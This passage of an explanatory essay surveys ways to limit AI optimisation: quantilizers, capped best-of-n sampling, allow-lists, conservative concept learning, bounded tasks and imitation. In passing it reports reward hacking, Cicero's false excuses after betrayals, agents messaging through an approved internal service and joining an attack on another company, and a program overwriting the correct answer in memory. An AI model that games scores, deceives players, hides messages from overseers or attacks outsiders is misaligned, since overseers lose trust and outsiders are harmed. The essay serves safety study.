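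MIRI also considers the objection that a system with a limited goal might build another system that maximises without limit. A quantilizer probably wouldn't, as long as people hardly ever do so. The protection again comes from the trusted distribution rather than from a rule against building such systems.

### Tests on language models

LessWrong's *Quantilization* calls the quantilizer more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. But language models supply one part it needs, since developers can sample as many human-like answers from them as they want. Best-of-$n$ sampling also has a similar guarantee. It can return a harmful answer only if at least one of its $n$ draws is harmful, so the chance that it returns one is at most $n$ times the model's usual rate of harmful answers.

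Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, studied how the true quality of the chosen answer depends on $n$. They proved that, under certain conditions, it either keeps moving in one direction or turns exactly once. When reward hacking occurs, quality rises, peaks and then falls, although the score keeps rising. Suppose that one answer in a hundred is worthless but gets the top score. The other answers have a true quality spread evenly between 0 and 1, which the score measures correctly. The average quality of the chosen answer is then as follows:

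| Answers drawn | Average true quality of the one chosen |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 0.36 |
| 1,000 | Almost 0 |

A developer who stops at about ten answers gets most of the benefit without knowing what the loophole is. Khalaf and colleagues wrote an algorithm that looks for the number of answers at which true quality peaks. It can also tune $\lambda$ in a softer form of selection, where the probability of choosing an answer with score $r$ is proportional to $e^{\lambda r}$. A small $\lambda$ makes the choice almost random, and a large one nearly always picks the top-scoring answer. In their experiments, limiting the search in these ways reduced reward hacking with little extra computation. The algorithm needs some answers whose true quality is known, so somebody still has to be able to tell good answers from bad ones.

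*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proposes lowering an answer's score more the less typical it is. The penalty should be small for the kinds of answers the model usually writes and large for strange ones. This method doesn't require foreseeing particular loopholes, but it assumes that they look strange. An empty claim to have solved the problem may look ordinary, and the penalty would then do little to stop it.

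Another safeguard limits the training itself. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, found that a model's internal settings change direction much more in runs with reward hacking than in clean runs. They therefore allowed only changes in the directions that clean training uses. On mathematical tasks, this delayed the exploitation of shortcuts and better preserved performance. The method requires a clean run for comparison, and it does not close the loophole.

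These experiments involve failures common enough to count, such as wrong answers to mathematics problems. Taylor's bound would be most valuable against rare disasters, but testing it directly on those would take millions of samples.

### Listing what is allowed instead of what is forbidden

A designer who forbids particular options has to think of all the bad ones, and the search will often replace a forbidden option with a similar one. Arbital suggests instead drawing a boundary around approved options and letting the system search only inside it.

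Suppose an AI agent could use 1,000 computer commands, 20 of them dangerous, and its designers have identified 15 of the dangerous ones. If they forbid those 15, the agent can still use the other five. If they instead allow only 50 commands that they have checked, the agent can use no dangerous commands, provided the checks were right, but it also loses 930 harmless ones. When a software update adds commands, the agent can use all of them if the designers keep a list of forbidden commands, and none if they keep a list of allowed ones. Leaving a command off the forbidden list can therefore cause harm, whereas leaving one off the allowed list only makes the agent less useful.

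Cicero, which Meta built to play the board game Diplomacy, shows how a ban on one behaviour can miss a close substitute. Players negotiate in ordinary language before they move, and Meta trained Cicero not to describe false plans, but this ban did not cover silence or false excuses. Dharna and colleagues report an account by Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on the project. When Cicero was about to betray someone, it drafted messages that were honest about its intentions, but a filter rejected them all as bad strategy, so Cicero sent nothing. In the next round it quite often apologised for not having seen the other player's message in time, and the player often forgave it.

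A list of approved options is a reliable safeguard only if each option is safe in every way the system might use it. That condition failed in OpenAI's test in July 2026, when agents exchanged messages through an internal service they had permission to use. Combinations are even harder to check. Fifty approved commands form 125,000 sequences of three, and some may do harm even if every command is safe by itself.

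### Learning a narrow boundary from examples

Nobody can list every acceptable meal or every acceptable route through a city, so a system needs a rule that covers new cases. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* proposes having it learn a rule that is simple but accepts as few things as possible. Suppose somebody says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 are examples of a concept and that 4, 14 and 28 are not. Several rules fit:

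| Rule | What it accepts |
|---|---|
| Odd numbers | Infinitely many numbers, including $9^{999}$ |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | Nine numbers |
| Prime numbers from 3 to 19 | Seven numbers |
| Only the four examples | Four numbers |

An ordinary learning system tends to choose the simplest rule, which also accepts the most unfamiliar cases. The last rule accepts no unfamiliar cases. A conservative system would choose one of the two middle rules.

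Arbital gives the example of an AI system that has to make a burrito. If the system learns only to separate five burritos from five other objects, nothing it has learned rules out poison unless one of the other objects was a poisoned burrito. The designers could add an example with botulinum toxin, but the system might then use ricin or a radioactive isotope. A narrow rule that accepts only burritos closely resembling the original five would exclude these poisons without the designers having to think of them, because none of the five contained poison.

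The rule has to describe real burritos and not pictures of them, since a poisoned burrito can look exactly like a safe one. A similar preference can apply to plans. A conservative system would buy ingredients and cook them instead of inventing a machine that assembles burritos from molecules.

This approach assumes that bad options differ from the examples in some way the system can detect. That may be false for familiar kinds of harm, because the narrow rule excludes options for being strange, and an ordinary option can be just as bad. Arbital describes a hypothetical system that has to produce smiles using only methods that already cause them. It wouldn't make molecular smiley faces, but it might give people heroin, an existing drug.

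A strong search can also look for the most extreme option that the rule still accepts. A narrower rule leaves less room for this but excludes more good options. When the examples fit both "prime numbers" and "odd numbers from 3 to 19", they can't show whether the system's rule is too broad or too narrow. The rule about odd numbers wrongly accepts 9 and 15 if the real concept is prime numbers, and the rule about primes wrongly rejects them if the real concept is odd numbers.

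### Goals that a system can finish

Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* defines a task as a goal that a system can achieve as fully as possible in a limited region and time, with limited effort. Filling the cauldron from the earlier example by one o'clock is a task, as long as the system accepts any plan that is likely enough to succeed instead of maximising the chance of success. "Make as many paperclips as possible" isn't a task, because more effort always produces more paperclips.

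Even then, the system could flood the workshop, and the goal does not restrict what it does after one o'clock. A limited task therefore still needs other safeguards.

A system given a limited task can ask its users questions before and during the work, as Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* points out. Its designers also have less to specify, since it is probably easier to describe an acceptable cure for cancer than everything people value. And the system may not need great abilities if the task is small. In *Limited AGI*, Yudkowsky describes the aim as avoiding a dangerous search altogether, rather than making sure that it returns the right answer. He warns that greater abilities help with almost any goal, so designers would have to prevent a system from acquiring them in many places.

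A small goal can still lead to large effects, so limits have to apply to the methods as well as the goal. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents had limited exercises to complete, yet hundreds of them joined an attack on another company. People can also misuse a powerful system, since those who can give it any order they like may give it bad ones.

### Imitating people

A system can also avoid searching for high scores by copying what people do. OpenAI suggested this as one remedy for CoastRunners, since nearly all human players try to finish the race. An imitator would have scored less than the circling boat but completed the course. In Taylor's terms, perfect imitation of the trusted distribution is a quantilizer with $q = 1$, and it causes no more expected harm than the people it copies.

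The designers then have to assume that people behave acceptably in the examples and that the copy is accurate, and either assumption can be wrong. A few bad examples can teach a bad habit, as when researchers planted empty answers in a model's training examples and later training strengthened them into regular exploits. Small errors can also lead a system into situations that no example covers, where it may have nothing suitable to copy. If it has a 1% chance at each step of doing something no person would do, it has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 steps.

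Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about how serious such errors would be. In the discussion under *Task-directed AGI*, Christiano imagined a safe system that asks a person before every important decision, then replaced most of the questions with predictions of the person's answers. He argued that the new system can fail catastrophically only if a prediction is wrong or the original system would have failed too. Predicting that people won't give orders that lead to their own deaths doesn't require a subtle understanding of human values.

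Yudkowsky replied that a strong search might find a proposal that a person would approve by mistake. The prediction of approval would be correct, but the result could still be fatal. His objection is strongest against systems that search for whatever people will approve. A system that only copies what people do is not optimised to find their mistakes, although it will copy their usual ones.

### The discoveries that these limits exclude

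AlphaGo estimated that a human player would choose Move 37 with a probability of one in 10,000. At that probability, a quantilizer based on human play with $q = 0.01$ could have chosen the move at most 1% of the time, even if it had ranked the move first. The limit depends on how rare a move is in human play, so it applies to good and bad moves alike.

A list of allowed bets based on expert play would also have ruled out the enormous bets made by the poker program Libratus. Noam Brown, who led the work on the program, said these bets were among the main things the professionals learned from the match and have since become much more popular in high-stakes games.

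A looser connection to human behaviour leaves more room for discoveries. As Dharna and colleagues note, the Diplomacy program Diplodocus learned partly from human play, but it still played Germany, traditionally an army power, mainly with fleets. This left one of its borders weak, but most opponents didn't attack because they saw no threat in a naval Germany. Zijlstra thinks experienced players could get better average results by copying this opening. He still doesn't play it in full, because he hates the idea of throwing away a game he would otherwise do well in. A player who avoids a risky opening gives up only some wins, but a designer might reasonably accept a much larger loss of performance to avoid an irreversible error.

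Designers can recover some of the lost discoveries by letting a search propose unusual options without acting on them. Arbital suggests that a conservative system could mark unusual steps in a plan and ask a person to approve them. This works well when checking is much easier than searching, as it was for the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which anyone can test with a calculator, but less well when the person can't judge a plan's effects. Even a search that only makes proposals needs a closed environment, since one of FunSearch's programs altered the correct answer in the computer's memory before anyone had read the program.
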